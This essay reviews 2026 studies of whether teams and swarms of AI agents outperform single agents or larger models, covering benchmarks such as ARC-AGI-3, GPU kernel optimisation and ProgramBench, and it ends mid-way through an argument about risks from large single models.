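The game LP85 is the best evidence for system-level emergence, so it is worth checking whether repeated attempts could explain the result. Park and colleagues give no margins of error for this game, but they report the counts needed to calculate them.

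A solo agent failed 64 times out of 64. If its true chance of success were *p*, the probability of that many failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^64, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.6%. A much higher rate would therefore be hard to reconcile with the data. At 4.6%, the chance that at least one of five independent agents succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.046)^5 ≈ 21%.

The teams succeeded in 13 of 20 trials (65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 85%). Even if five independent agents had a 21% chance of success, they would succeed in 13 or more of 20 trials only about once in 40,000 repetitions. LP85 was picked afterwards as the most striking of 25 games, but multiplying the probability by 25 to allow for that still gives only about 1 in 1,600.

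Repeated attempts therefore don't explain the result, and neither does a larger budget for one agent. When Park and colleagues gave a single agent five times the usual number of actions, it scored no higher than 10% on any level of LP85, while the teams still scored 90% on level five. On SB26, the single agent with the larger budget never finished the game.

However, the team's ability depends on how many actions it can take. Park and colleagues also made five agents share the actions normally available to one. On LP85, these teams never got past the first level and did worse than a single agent with the same total. Each agent seems to need enough actions to explore before it has anything useful to report.

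By the ordinary standard of a test, the team has an ability that its members lack, though a solo agent may occasionally succeed. If a solo agent's true success rate were 4.6%, 23 independent agents would match the team, and if it were 1%, it would take 105. The data are also consistent with a rate of exactly zero, in which case no number of independent agents would be enough.

The teams' instructions also include general advice that the solo agents' instructions lack, such as never stopping while time remains and switching to a completely different approach after three attempts without progress. A lone agent could follow that advice too, but Park and colleagues don't report testing this. Some of the gain could therefore come from better instructions, although it is hard to believe that they account for a rise from zero to 65%.

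### What the team costs

Agents in teams and independent agents had the same number of actions each, but a team of five produced about 24 million output tokens, nearly twice as many as five independent agents. The fairer comparison is therefore with about ten independent agents, which would solve roughly 3.9% of games according to the solo counts, less than half the team's 8.0%.

At small budgets, the independent agents did better than the teams. Communication began to help only after about 400,000 output tokens per agent, a delay that Park and colleagues call a coordination tax. After that, the teams needed fewer tokens to reach any given success rate above 1%. Independent agents needed 3.8 times as many tokens to match a team of three and 4.9 times as many to match a team of five.

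The notes also helped the average team member. ARC-AGI-3's official metric divides the number of actions a human needed on a level by the number the agent used and squares the result, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as a human earns a quarter of the credit. On this metric, a solo agent averaged 3.8%. The average member of a five-agent team scored 8.9%, about the same as the best of five independent agents.

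These gains are small compared with those from better models. Park and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 partly because it usually fails on the benchmark, and they note that newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily.

### Packing shapes and shrinking a classifier

Two other tasks were closer to research. In the first, agents wrote a program to pack polyominoes (shapes made of joined squares) into the smallest possible rectangle. The program had two seconds for each of 70 hidden cases of 100 to 10,000 pieces. Its score was the average share of the rectangle that the pieces filled. Agents could submit as often as they liked and saw their score each time.

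Park and colleagues compared 60 solo runs of Sonnet 4.6 with 20 teams of three. Every run lasted three hours, so both setups had the same total agent time. The best team scored 0.945 and the best solo agent 0.883. The previous record, 0.894, also came from a group of agents, four copies of the stronger Claude Opus 4.6.

They then allowed up to 72 hours for 12 solo runs and two teams of four with each model. The best Opus team scored 0.922, compared with 0.893 for the best solo run. The Sonnet scores were 0.910 and 0.891. The solo agents had more total time here, since 12 agents worked alone and only eight in teams. But these scores all come from the best run of each kind, so they are weak evidence about a typical run. Luck clearly mattered, because the best three-hour team beat both of the best 72-hour teams.

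The logs of the winning three-hour team show how an ability can build up across agents. The team's early methods placed each piece as low as possible, and their scores stalled near 0.80 because they left gaps that later pieces couldn't fill. One agent proposed choosing the position where a piece touches the most occupied squares, but its version was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the first agent's message without reading the code, made it much faster, and used the saved time to try every rotation. This took the score past 0.90. A third agent then also counted contact with the walls of the rectangle. The best solo agent also tried the contact rule but never reached the same quality within three hours.

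In the second task, agents had to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset with at least 99.4% accuracy. Park and colleagues gave a team of four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 96 hours. The team's best program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best of four independent runs. The smallest human solution the researchers knew of was 2,461 bytes.

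Again, the final program combined work from several agents. One agent succeeded with a compact network that reuses the same filters nine times, and within ten minutes the others had adopted it. Later, that agent's version was 1,993 bytes, while the team's best was 1,970. The agent combined its version with a teammate's smaller output layer and got 1,959 bytes. The teammate saved the last two bytes by reordering some of the numbers.

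The digit experiment had only one team, so nobody knows how often a team would do this well. The human record is also a weak baseline, since it is an open-source model that Park and colleagues retrained and compressed. The agents could check qualifying candidates repeatedly against the final test, and the winning program got 99.41% of 10,000 images right, one image more than the minimum, so some of its success may come from selecting a lucky score. But the solo agents had the same opportunity, and the gap between 1,957 and 3,160 bytes is large.

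### Passing on progress

Park and colleagues explain the gains with a simple model. Suppose a task requires *m* improvements in a fixed order, and agent *i* would take time *X*ᵢⱼ to find improvement *j*. An independent agent has to find them all, so the fastest of several agents takes

T(best) = the smallest of the agents' total times.

In a team, everyone moves on as soon as one member finds the next improvement. The team therefore takes

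T(team) = the sum, over all *m* improvements, of the smallest *X*ᵢⱼ.

For example, one agent might take 1, 5 and 2 hours to make three improvements, and a second agent might take 4, 1 and 4 hours. Working alone, they would finish in 8 and 9 hours. Together they would need 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 hours.

The advantage grows quickly with the number of steps. Park and colleagues assume that the time to each discovery is random and that an hour of failure doesn't change the chance of success in the next hour. Suppose that each of five agents can work for half the time that one agent would need on average. Their model then gives these chances of finishing:

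| Improvements needed | Best of five independent agents | Team of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 92% |
| 3 | 65% | 98% |
| 10 | 15% | Over 99.9% |

Communication makes no difference on a one-step task, because there is nothing to pass on. On a ten-step task that independent agents usually fail, the team is almost certain to succeed. On a graph of success against task length, only the team would seem to have the ability.

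The model assumes that agents can tell when an improvement is real. They need a verifier they can use while they work, such as a score or a completed level, or the team may build on a mistake. The model also assumes that agents keep searching in different directions after they share a discovery. If five agents fall into two groups whose members copy one another, the team is only as fast as two agents.

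Past failures don't matter in the model, so a single agent with five times as long should do exactly as well as a team of five, but on LP85 it did far worse. Park and colleagues present the model only as a teaching example, and real agents can get stuck. A lone agent that misunderstands a rule may waste any number of extra actions, while a teammate with another idea can correct it. The long record of one agent's actions might also be harder for the language model to use than a teammate's short notes. A useful further test would be to restart one agent several times, giving it the notes from its earlier attempts.

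### Tasks on which teams gained nothing

Park and colleagues also report a failure on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 realistic command-line tasks for agents. A single Sonnet 4.6 agent completed 52.5% of the tasks, and a team of two completed 60.7%. But when two agents worked independently, at least one succeeded on 62.4%. The last two figures differ by only one or two tasks, and there were only two team trials, so communication seems to have made no clear difference.

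The comparison somewhat favored the independent agents, because they produced two separate results and the official grader counted a success if either was right. The team had to agree on one result, as it would in ordinary use. Park and colleagues think the main problem was that the official grader runs only after the agents have finished. In one task, for instance, the check available to the agents tested whether people could join a mailing list, while the official grader also tested whether they could leave it.

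Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) studied a very different kind of team in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*. A planner sets a goal every few steps, an executor chooses each action, and a critic adds a short correction when progress stalls. All three roles used the same 7-billion-parameter model without further training. The researchers used an automatic search to improve only the instructions for each role. They allowed the same total number of model calls for the team's search as for the single agent's.

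On 134 household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 80% of the time (*p* = 0.80). The team made 32.2 model calls per task in the final test, compared with 18.0 for the single agent. In a simulation of online shopping, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245, though this gap could also be due to chance.

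The search left the planner's and critic's instructions empty, and the critic never changed the executor's decision. This is good evidence that the extra roles did nothing useful, but weaker evidence that no such team could help. The team solved nine ALFWorld tasks that the single agent failed, and the single agent solved seven that the team failed. With numbers this small, the team could still have an advantage of up to about seven percentage points.

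The result also doesn't contradict the one on LP85. The team of agents in Dylan and colleagues' study takes one action at a time along one line of play. Its members never explore different routes in parallel, so they have no separate discoveries to share.

Whether a team helps may also depend on how well a single agent does. Researchers at Google and MIT compared 180 configurations of agents and found that adding more agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, according to Tom's Hardware Italia's *Cari aziende, più agenti IA non garantiscono risultati migliori*. Single agents succeeded less than 1% of the time on ARC-AGI-3, 53% on Terminal-Bench and 75% on ALFWorld, and teams showed a clear gain over independent attempts or an equal search budget only on ARC-AGI-3. The shopping simulation fits this pattern less well, because the single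 agent's score was low and the team still didn't help. The Google and MIT researchers also found that teams did badly when each step depended on the one before, because an early error spread through the rest of the work.

This seems to conflict with Park and colleagues' model, in which the tasks that favour teams are those with many sequential steps. But in that model, a verifier confirms each step before any agent builds on it. Without that check, errors have more chances to spread in a longer chain.

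Teams can also fail because they try to agree. Earlier studies that Park and colleagues review found agents deferring to a wrong majority, or compromising between an expert and teammates who knew less. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard devised a game in which each agent sees part of a national flag and the group has to decide which country it belongs to. Beyond its own part of the flag, each agent has only the others' opinions to go by. The game ends when at least 85% of the agents agree for three rounds. According to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, the best number of agents was 16. Smaller groups couldn't collect enough evidence, and larger ones split into opposing camps. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* reports that teams of different models did better than teams of one model, much as an ensemble benefits when its models make different errors.

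### Work that agents can divide

Programming is a more practical test, because different agents can study or write different parts of a large program. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which a lead agent splits up the task, hands parts to workers and combines the results. The main experiments used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which agents get a finished program and its documentation, but not its code, and must write a program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests determine the score.

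Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored higher than a single Sol agent, but they cost three to seven times as much and were slower in most arrangements. When the lead agent waited for its workers, teams took about 3.5 to 3.8 times as long as one agent. When the lead kept working, they took 1.4 to 3.1 times as long. However, a lead with little guidance sometimes finished the job before its workers had reported, which lowered the score by about six points.

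Samway and colleagues didn't give the single agent an equal budget, so their results don't show that teams are better than several independent attempts. They do show where the extra money was most useful. The researchers measured efficiency as

(team score − solo score) / (team cost − solo cost).

Teams that used workers only to plan gained 3.8 points per additional $100, while no other use of workers gained more than 2.4. These teams scored as well as teams that used workers throughout, at half the cost, because workers could investigate different features of the hidden program at the same time. Adding planners continued to help as teams grew. Beyond four workers, additional programmers mostly split the code into more files for the lead to join, and additional testers found little new.

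On a second benchmark, agents received an outline that named the program's files and functions. Much of the planning was already done, and workers were more useful for writing code. The value of a team therefore depends on which parts of the remaining work can be divided among agents.

A team can also mix strong and cheap models. Samway and colleagues found that a team with Sol as the lead and Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, as the workers got 47.5% of the all-Sol team's gain for 13.9% of its additional cost, provided that the workers only planned. The Luna workers could collect information for the lead, but when they wrote the code, the team scored lower than Sol did alone.

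*Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared a team and a single agent with the same number of tokens. The task was to write the fastest possible GPU kernels, which are small programs for graphics chips. On one kernel for DeepSeek's models, a single Claude agent reached 51% of the speed of an expert's version, while the team reached 74%. With a larger budget, the team's kernel became about 1.2 times as fast as the expert's.

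Speed is easy to measure, so this task has the kind of verifier that Park and colleagues consider important. But Cao and colleagues ran each system only twice and reported the better result. Their system also has a supervisor that analyses each failure and reorganises the team. A fixed team of four, running on a slightly newer model, reached only 55%.

The supervisor's records show why organisation mattered. One early team recommended a better way to use the chip, but the next three ignored the advice because it was in that team's own report and not in the shared notes. The supervisor then added an agent to collect findings into one plan, and the next team tested the method successfully. On other occasions, the supervisor replaced the team with a single agent. The gain may therefore come as much from good notes and fresh starts as from having several agents at once.

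### Better results or faster ones

Anthropic's results mostly suggest that adding agents speeds up work rather than creating new abilities. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the tests, which appear in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. Going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, and adding more brought much smaller gains. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

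Anthropic's August 2026 research on finding software vulnerabilities is similar. As Park and colleagues summarise it, agents that coordinated found more vulnerabilities than independent agents, but they also used more tokens and searched more of the software. In the parts that both groups searched, Claude Mythos Preview needed about the same number of tokens per vulnerability whether or not the agents coordinated.

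Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has estimated how efficiently additional agents increase speed. He borrowed a formula that economists use for human teams, in which *n* workers together are

*n*^λ

times as fast as one. If λ is 1, doubling the team doubles its speed. If it is below 1, workers increasingly get in one another's way. Understanding AI reports that Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for people. The formula then gives these speeds relative to one agent:

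| Agents | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 63 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 251 | 631 |

At the middle value, 100 agents finish about 16 times as fast as one, so they use roughly six times as much total agent time, which can be worthwhile for urgent work. The formula describes only tasks that one agent could eventually finish. If a single agent would never finish LP85, no value of λ describes it.

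### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a swarm of about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Other mathematicians need a long time to check a proof of this importance, so a month after the announcement, it is best treated as OpenAI's claim rather than an established result.

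Even if the proof is correct, it may be weak evidence about swarms. OpenAI used a powerful model that it had not released, so the result could come from the model, the number of agents or both. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, credits the model: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said in a podcast interview quoted by Understanding AI. He also said that he had no evidence the problem needed 10,000 agents and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tried the smaller number because such runs are expensive.

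Brown's opinion carries some weight because he has been the public face of OpenAI's multi-agent work and has reason to emphasise its importance. But his 10% estimate is a guess without the smaller run.

The run lasted 88 hours, so 10,000 agents would have worked for a total of about 100 years. Ord's estimates suggest that, with λ at 0.6, 1,000 agents might have needed about two weeks and a single agent about two and a half years. This extrapolates his formula a long way, from GPT-5.6 Sol to a different model and a much harder task. It also assumes that a single agent would eventually succeed, which nobody has tested.

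The ability to cooperate may come from improvements in the individual model. Brown said that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their work. OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. Brown attributes the progress mainly to models becoming more general and powerful. If he is right, teams of older or smaller models might gain much less from communicating.

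Ramez Naam, a futurist, argues that swarms face even steeper diminishing returns when the goal is to solve harder problems than when it is to finish sooner. He considers several rates of diminishing returns. If output grows as the number of agents to the power 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. Logarithmic growth is slower still in the long run, because each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount of output. Naam thinks the evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic growth or worse, though he concedes there is less data than he would like.

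Ord mainly challenges the idea that millions of AI researchers working in parallel could improve AI at an explosive rate. One model he discusses assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Under his middle estimate, doubling the number of agents would make the work only about 1.5 times as fast.

Naam and Ord measure different things, so both could be right. A swarm may solve problems within its members' reach much faster without being able to solve much harder ones. In AI research, though, faster experiments can also lead to a more capable next model. Brown doesn't expect a hundredfold acceleration soon but doesn't rule out a threefold one.

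LP85 is the clearest counterexample to Naam's view that more agents mainly add speed, though it involved only five agents, which got immediate feedback on their progress. Many AI research problems also allow frequent measurement, so they may suit teams better than his argument implies. But Naam doubts that parallel agents will produce the new concepts he thinks continued self-improvement would require, and a puzzle game with six to ten levels is weak evidence against that doubt.

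## Whether many smaller models can replace one larger model

Most successful teams so far have used strong models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, so their results don't test the premise that combining smaller models fails to produce a larger model's abilities. A direct test would compare many small models with one large model and give both similar resources.

### A hundred small agents

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came close to such a test. The small model was Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Agents running on it worked on 12 long tasks, such as writing fast GPU kernels, locating a hidden source of groundwater pollution, completing formal proofs and exploiting a browser vulnerability. Each agent usually had 12 hours, and a program scored the results.

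The researchers compared 100 independent agents with ten separate teams of ten. On four tasks, they also tested a single team of 100. In every case, only the best result counted. Team members worked in their own sandboxes and shared a forum where they could post findings and scores. No agent had a special role.

The best of ten teams beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The average gain across all tasks was 27%, but more than half of that came from one task, the Carleson formalisation, in which agents fill in missing proofs in a computer-checked version of a mathematical theorem. The best independent agent completed 19% of the proofs, and the best team completed 55%. Without this task, the average gain is about 12%.

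A kernel task gives better evidence of system-level emergence. The independent agents' scores clustered just below 12. The best of 100 reached 11.8, and eight of the ten teams beat that. As on LP85, the teams regularly got past a point where separate copies stopped. But the kernel task used a much smaller model than the leading ones, and the teams' gain was a faster program rather than a solved game.

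Teams did slightly worse than independent agents on another kernel task, where almost every attempt failed. Wang and colleagues think the agents had too few successes to share.

Splitting 100 agents into ten teams of ten beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks. Agents tend to copy the best solution so far, which helps a small team but can stop a large one from exploring. In one team of nine, six agents resubmitted a teammate's new solution within ten minutes. However, the researchers ran only one or two teams of 100 per task. The forum's index also didn't show those teams all the older posts, so a better forum might help them.

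The exact margins are uncertain even for teams of ten. Each task had only 10 or 11 team runs, so the figure for the best of ten teams depends almost entirely on one run. The comparison at half the budget is more reliable, and the teams won it on 11 of 12 tasks.

### Why a consistent model gains little from repetition

Wang and colleagues explain these results with a simple model. Suppose the scores of separate attempts follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, which measures how much the scores vary. The expected best of *N* attempts is then approximately

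*μ* + *σ*√(2 ln *N*).

A higher mean helps at any number of attempts, while variation helps only when there are repeated attempts, and each further attempt adds less. The approximation is too high when *N* is small. The exact multiplier of *σ* is about 1.2 for 5 attempts, 1.5 for 10 and 2.5 for 100.

If *B* agents form teams of *k*, there are *B*/*k* attempts, and each team has its own mean and standard deviation:

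*μ*ₖ + *σ*ₖ√(2 ln(*B*/*k*)).

One team of 100 is a single attempt, so the second term is zero and only the mean remains. Independent agents get the most attempts but have a low mean. Teams of ten fall in between. With 100 agents and equal standard deviations, a team of ten needs a mean about one standard deviation above a single agent's to make up for having a tenth as many attempts. The actual means were between 0.5 and 4.4 standard deviations higher.

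The task of classifying the nodes of a network shows how this affects a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One Sol agent scored 83.0 on average and the best of five scored 84.6, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4. The expected scores below follow from the exact multipliers:

| One attempt | Mean | Standard deviation | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen agent | 52.1 | 11.8 | 66 | 70 |
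| A team of ten Qwen agents | 79.0 | 8.5 | 89 | 92 |
| One Sol agent | 83.0 | About 1.4 | 85 | 85 |

Sol scores higher than a Qwen team on the first attempt. Repeated attempts add 13 points to the team's score but only about two to Sol's, because Sol's attempts are so similar to each other.

The formula also shows why repeated attempts can't make up for every shortfall in a model's average score. A model whose average is three standard deviations below the required score needs about 450 attempts to reach it, while one whose average is five standard deviations below needs around two million.

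Even this is optimistic, because a bell curve has no upper limit and a real model may have one. On the kernel task where agents got stuck just below 12, the formula predicted that teams would gain 0.8%, but they gained 40%. It overestimated what independent agents could do because it assumed that some of the 100 agents would score above that limit. It correctly predicted which arrangement would win on nine of the 12 tasks.

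### The same money spent on a larger model

Eight tasks had enough Sol runs to compare the models at equal cost. For the price of five Sol agents, teams of Qwen agents did better on four tasks and Sol on the other four. On the Carleson formalisation, one Sol agent beat one Qwen team, but eight Qwen teams completed 52.0% of the missing proofs, while the best of five Sol agents completed 47.9%. The teams led by more on a geophysics task, 29.0 to 19.7. Sol stayed ahead on the pollution task and an ad-placement contest, where its average was higher. It also won the kernel task, because its scores varied more between runs and one attempt reached 20.2.

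Copies of a smaller model, working in groups, matched or beat what is presumably a much larger one on several difficult tasks, so the premise doesn't hold as a general rule. OpenAI doesn't publish Sol's parameter count, so its size is a guess based on its price and performance.

Equal cost also doesn't mean equal compute. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen on their own GPUs and charged each agent about $18 for its share of the GPUs, but they priced Sol at OpenAI's per-token rates, which may be far from the cost of running it. When they priced Qwen by the token as well, the best Qwen arrangement matched or beat Sol on six of the eight tasks. The Sol agents also worked independently. A team of them might have done better for the same money, but that would be a combination of large models.

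The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* reports a similar result from a system in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to act. Teams of weaker agents did better than one stronger system in several of the tests.

Wang and colleagues' result depends on automatic scoring. A program scored every task, although on two tasks it graded only the final file. Without automatic scoring, someone would have to find the good result among eight teams' work, which the researchers concede would be a separate problem.

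A 27-billion-parameter model from 2026 is also fairly capable on its own. It can write working GPU kernels, though it has less than a sixth of GPT-3's parameters. A single agent averaged above zero on every task, including 3.5% on the Carleson formalisation. The teams extended abilities that their members already had to some degree, so the experiment doesn't show that a group can gain an ability that none of its members has.

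On the browser task, the most relevant to security, such teams fell far short of a stronger model. The best of 100 independent Qwen agents reached the sixth of 16 milestones, and the best of ten teams reached the seventh. Agents running the stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reached all 16, and fewer were needed when they worked independently than when they worked in teams. Teamwork also added less with this model, clearly helping on only two or three of the eight tasks where the researchers tried it.

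### A newer model instead of a team

A better model outperformed a team more dramatically on ARC-AGI-3. Park and colleagues' teams of five Sonnet 4.6 agents solved 8.0% of the public games. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra as a single model. It scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

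These percentages measure different things, because Park and colleagues counted only games that a team finished, while Astra's score uses the benchmark's official metric, which gives partial credit. On that metric, the average member of a team of five scored 8.9%, which is a better figure to compare with Astra's.

The games also differed, because the foundation tested Astra on an unpublished set. Astra's score also depended on the harness. It reached 99.9% on the same day with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long records of past actions. A different harness might have improved the Sonnet teams' results, but probably not enough to close the gap. The teams of five failed to solve 21 of the 25 games in any trial, so even solving the other four every time would have given them only 16%.

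Replacing the model therefore seems to have helped far more than combining five copies of the old one. But Sonnet 4.6 isn't a small model, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of Astra's advantage comes from its size rather than better training. The comparison shows that improvements in individual models can quickly exceed the benefit of using a team, but not that a larger model is necessary.

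### Small models on a broad search

Much smaller models can compete with larger ones when a task divides into separate parts. In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to work as a team. A lead agent splits a request into parts and sends them to as many as ten subagents, which search for answers at the same time. The lead then assembles the results or assigns more work. All the agents use the same parameters, but each has its own instructions and record of its work.

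They tested the team on WideSearch, a set of 200 requests for tables of facts about many items. The scores below, called F1, combine how much of the system's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it found:

| System | Individual entries | Complete rows |
|---|---|---|
| One untrained 4B agent | 20.1% | 3.0% |
| Team of untrained 4B agents | 31.2% | 8.4% |
| One trained 4B agent | 28.1% | 6.5% |
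| Team of trained 4B agents | 40.0% | 15.3% |
| One DeepSeek-R1 agent (671B) | 41.3% | 20.7% |

The team of smaller models filled in individual table entries almost as well as a model with about 170 times as many parameters. It did worse on complete rows, which require several related facts to be correct. Each of the five systems produced a fully correct table less than 1% of the time.

Teamwork and training contributed similar amounts to the small model's score. Training also helped it manage a larger team. The trained team kept improving up to ten subagents, but with an untrained lead model, performance fell at ten. Xu and colleagues suggest that the untrained lead couldn't reconcile so many conflicting answers.

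The team and DeepSeek-R1 didn't have matched budgets, since the team could run many searches at once while DeepSeek-R1 worked alone. DeepSeek-R1 also didn't get the special training. Gemini 3 Pro, a larger model, wrote the questions and answers for half of the small model's training data. The team therefore needed a large model for training, as in distillation, but not while it worked.

Broad search suits small models because each fact is easy to look up and few lookups depend on one another. On ordinary questions with a single answer, the trained team averaged 59.0% and the trained single agent 57.0%.

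Small models might also be able to complete a long chain of dependent steps if the steps are small enough. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would complete 1,000 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. If three copies voted on every step and made independent errors, the chance would rise to 99.7%. But somebody has to divide the task into steps that a small model can do, and for a difficult project that may be the hardest part.

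### Large planners with cheap workers

Some developers use a strong model to divide the task and cheaper models to do the rest. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes an experiment at Cursor, which makes AI programming tools. Its swarms had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from the 835-page manual alone, without access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Planner agents divided the project and made the design decisions, while worker agents wrote the code.

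Cursor tried four swarms, each made up of planners and workers. In two swarms, one frontier model filled both roles. In the other two, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 did the planning and a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, did the work. After four hours, all four swarms passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite, and all eventually passed 100%. The swarm with GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565, while the one with Opus 4.8 and Composer workers cost $1,339.

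In the cheaper swarm, the workers accounted for the vast majority of the tokens but only about a third of the cost. Lin concludes that a large project needs a frontier model at only a few points, mainly to first divide the work and to make the important design choices. Once a strong planner has written detailed instructions, cheaper models only have to follow them.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that the planner has to be strong, because Cursor never tried a cheap one. If a swarm with a Composer planner had failed, that would have been good evidence that the planner supplies the crucial ability, while success would have been a striking case of smaller models replacing a large one. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone but graded their work only informally, so the swarm may have made the project cheaper without making anything new possible.

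Some of the swarm's ability evidently depended on the software that organised the models. An earlier version of Cursor's swarm used the same models and scored between 11% and 77%. With Grok 4.5, the earlier version's agents produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits before Cursor paused the run in its second hour. The new version's agents produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours, partly because planners recorded their decisions in shared documents and a neutral agent resolved conflicts.

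The workers' quality can matter too. In Samway and colleagues' experiments, a team in which Sol led and cheap workers wrote the code did worse than Sol alone. Composer's success suggests that a cheap worker can be good enough for some projects, though Cursor has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

Small models have had mixed results as managers. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a Qwen agent that assigned all the work. On the three tasks they report, the managed teams did worse than teams without a manager and worse than independent agents. On the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team without a manager scored 76.5. They blame the arrangement because workers had to wait for instructions and couldn't hear from one another. A stronger manager might have had the same problem. Xu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter lead did much better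 after training, but only on a narrow kind of task that is easy to divide.

### Whether cooperation needs capable members

Adding more small models will not always help if cooperation requires a capable model. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents on 100 tasks in an online role-playing game. The agents had different skills and equipment and could coordinate only by chat. One task required miners, a smelter and smiths to produce a set of weapons.

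Teams of Gemini 3 Flash agents succeeded on 52% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 45%, GPT-5 Mini on 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B on 20%. The Gemini teams succeeded only 23% of the time when the agents couldn't send messages, and a single agent with all the roles and equipment succeeded 29% of the time. But sending more messages didn't always help. The GPT-5 Mini agents sent four times as many as the Gemini agents and succeeded less often.

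The ranking doesn't show which models are best at cooperating, because some may just be better at the game. Shu and colleagues ran the tests without communication only on Gemini. Parameter count was a poor predictor of success. Teams of a 30-billion-parameter model, Muse-Glimmer, succeeded on 38% of the tasks, nearly twice the rate for the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia avoided this problem by removing the task. Each agent in a group begins with one of two meaningless options. The program repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it the other agents' current choices and prompts it to choose again. The agents have no memory of earlier rounds, no reason to prefer either option and no instruction to agree.

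The researchers tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Nearly all followed the same formula. If *m* is the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second, the chance that an agent chooses the first option is

½[1 + tanh(*βm*)].

The number *β*, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. When *β* is zero, the agent chooses at random. With a 60–40 split, *m* is 0.2, and an agent chooses the more popular option about 60% of the time if *β* is 1 and 77% of the time if *β* is 3. Physicists use the same formula to describe how the atoms in a simple magnet line up.

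A larger group needs a stronger majority force. When everyone else agrees, an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2*β*), so a group of *N* would have roughly *N* × e^(−2*β*) dissenters at any time. Complete agreement becomes likely once that number falls below one, which happens when

*β* > ½ ln *N*.

The threshold rises from about 2.0 for 50 agents to 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew, so each of these models has a group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

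They found that the limit grows exponentially with a model's score on MMLU. This supports the idea that a group's coordination depends on how capable each member is, but it is weak evidence about the effect of size, because most of the models' developers don't publish parameter counts and the trend is based on a handful of models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4 Turbo, yet its limit is less than a tenth as large, so something other than general capability must also affect the limit.

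De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the agents' agreement shows "a basic ingredient is in place", not that they can work together on complex tasks. Cooperation would also require them to divide work, understand what others know and resist a majority that is wrong. A strong tendency to follow the majority could make that resistance harder, and it can lead a group into harmful agreement.

The game also requires very little of a language model. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) reproduced it and several other simulations after replacing every agent with a simple statistical rule that has at most 12 adjustable numbers.

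Agents do much worse when they have to negotiate. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes a game in which agents exchange messages to try to agree on a number, and none has a reason to prefer one number over another. Even when no agent was trying to disrupt the group, they often failed to reach a valid agreement, usually because they ran out of time or stopped making progress. Larger groups failed more often.

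The agent teams in Wang and colleagues' study avoided this difficulty because their members never had to agree. Each agent could develop its own solution and reuse what worked for others, and the scorer selected the best result. Without a scorer, a group of small models would have to choose among its own results, and there is much weaker evidence that such a group can replace a larger model.

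## The argument that larger single models are the main danger

The case for concentrating on large single models has five steps:

1. New abilities appear in larger models.
2. Some of those abilities will be dangerous.
3. Nobody can foresee them by studying smaller models.
4. A single model can use them without showing its intermediate steps.
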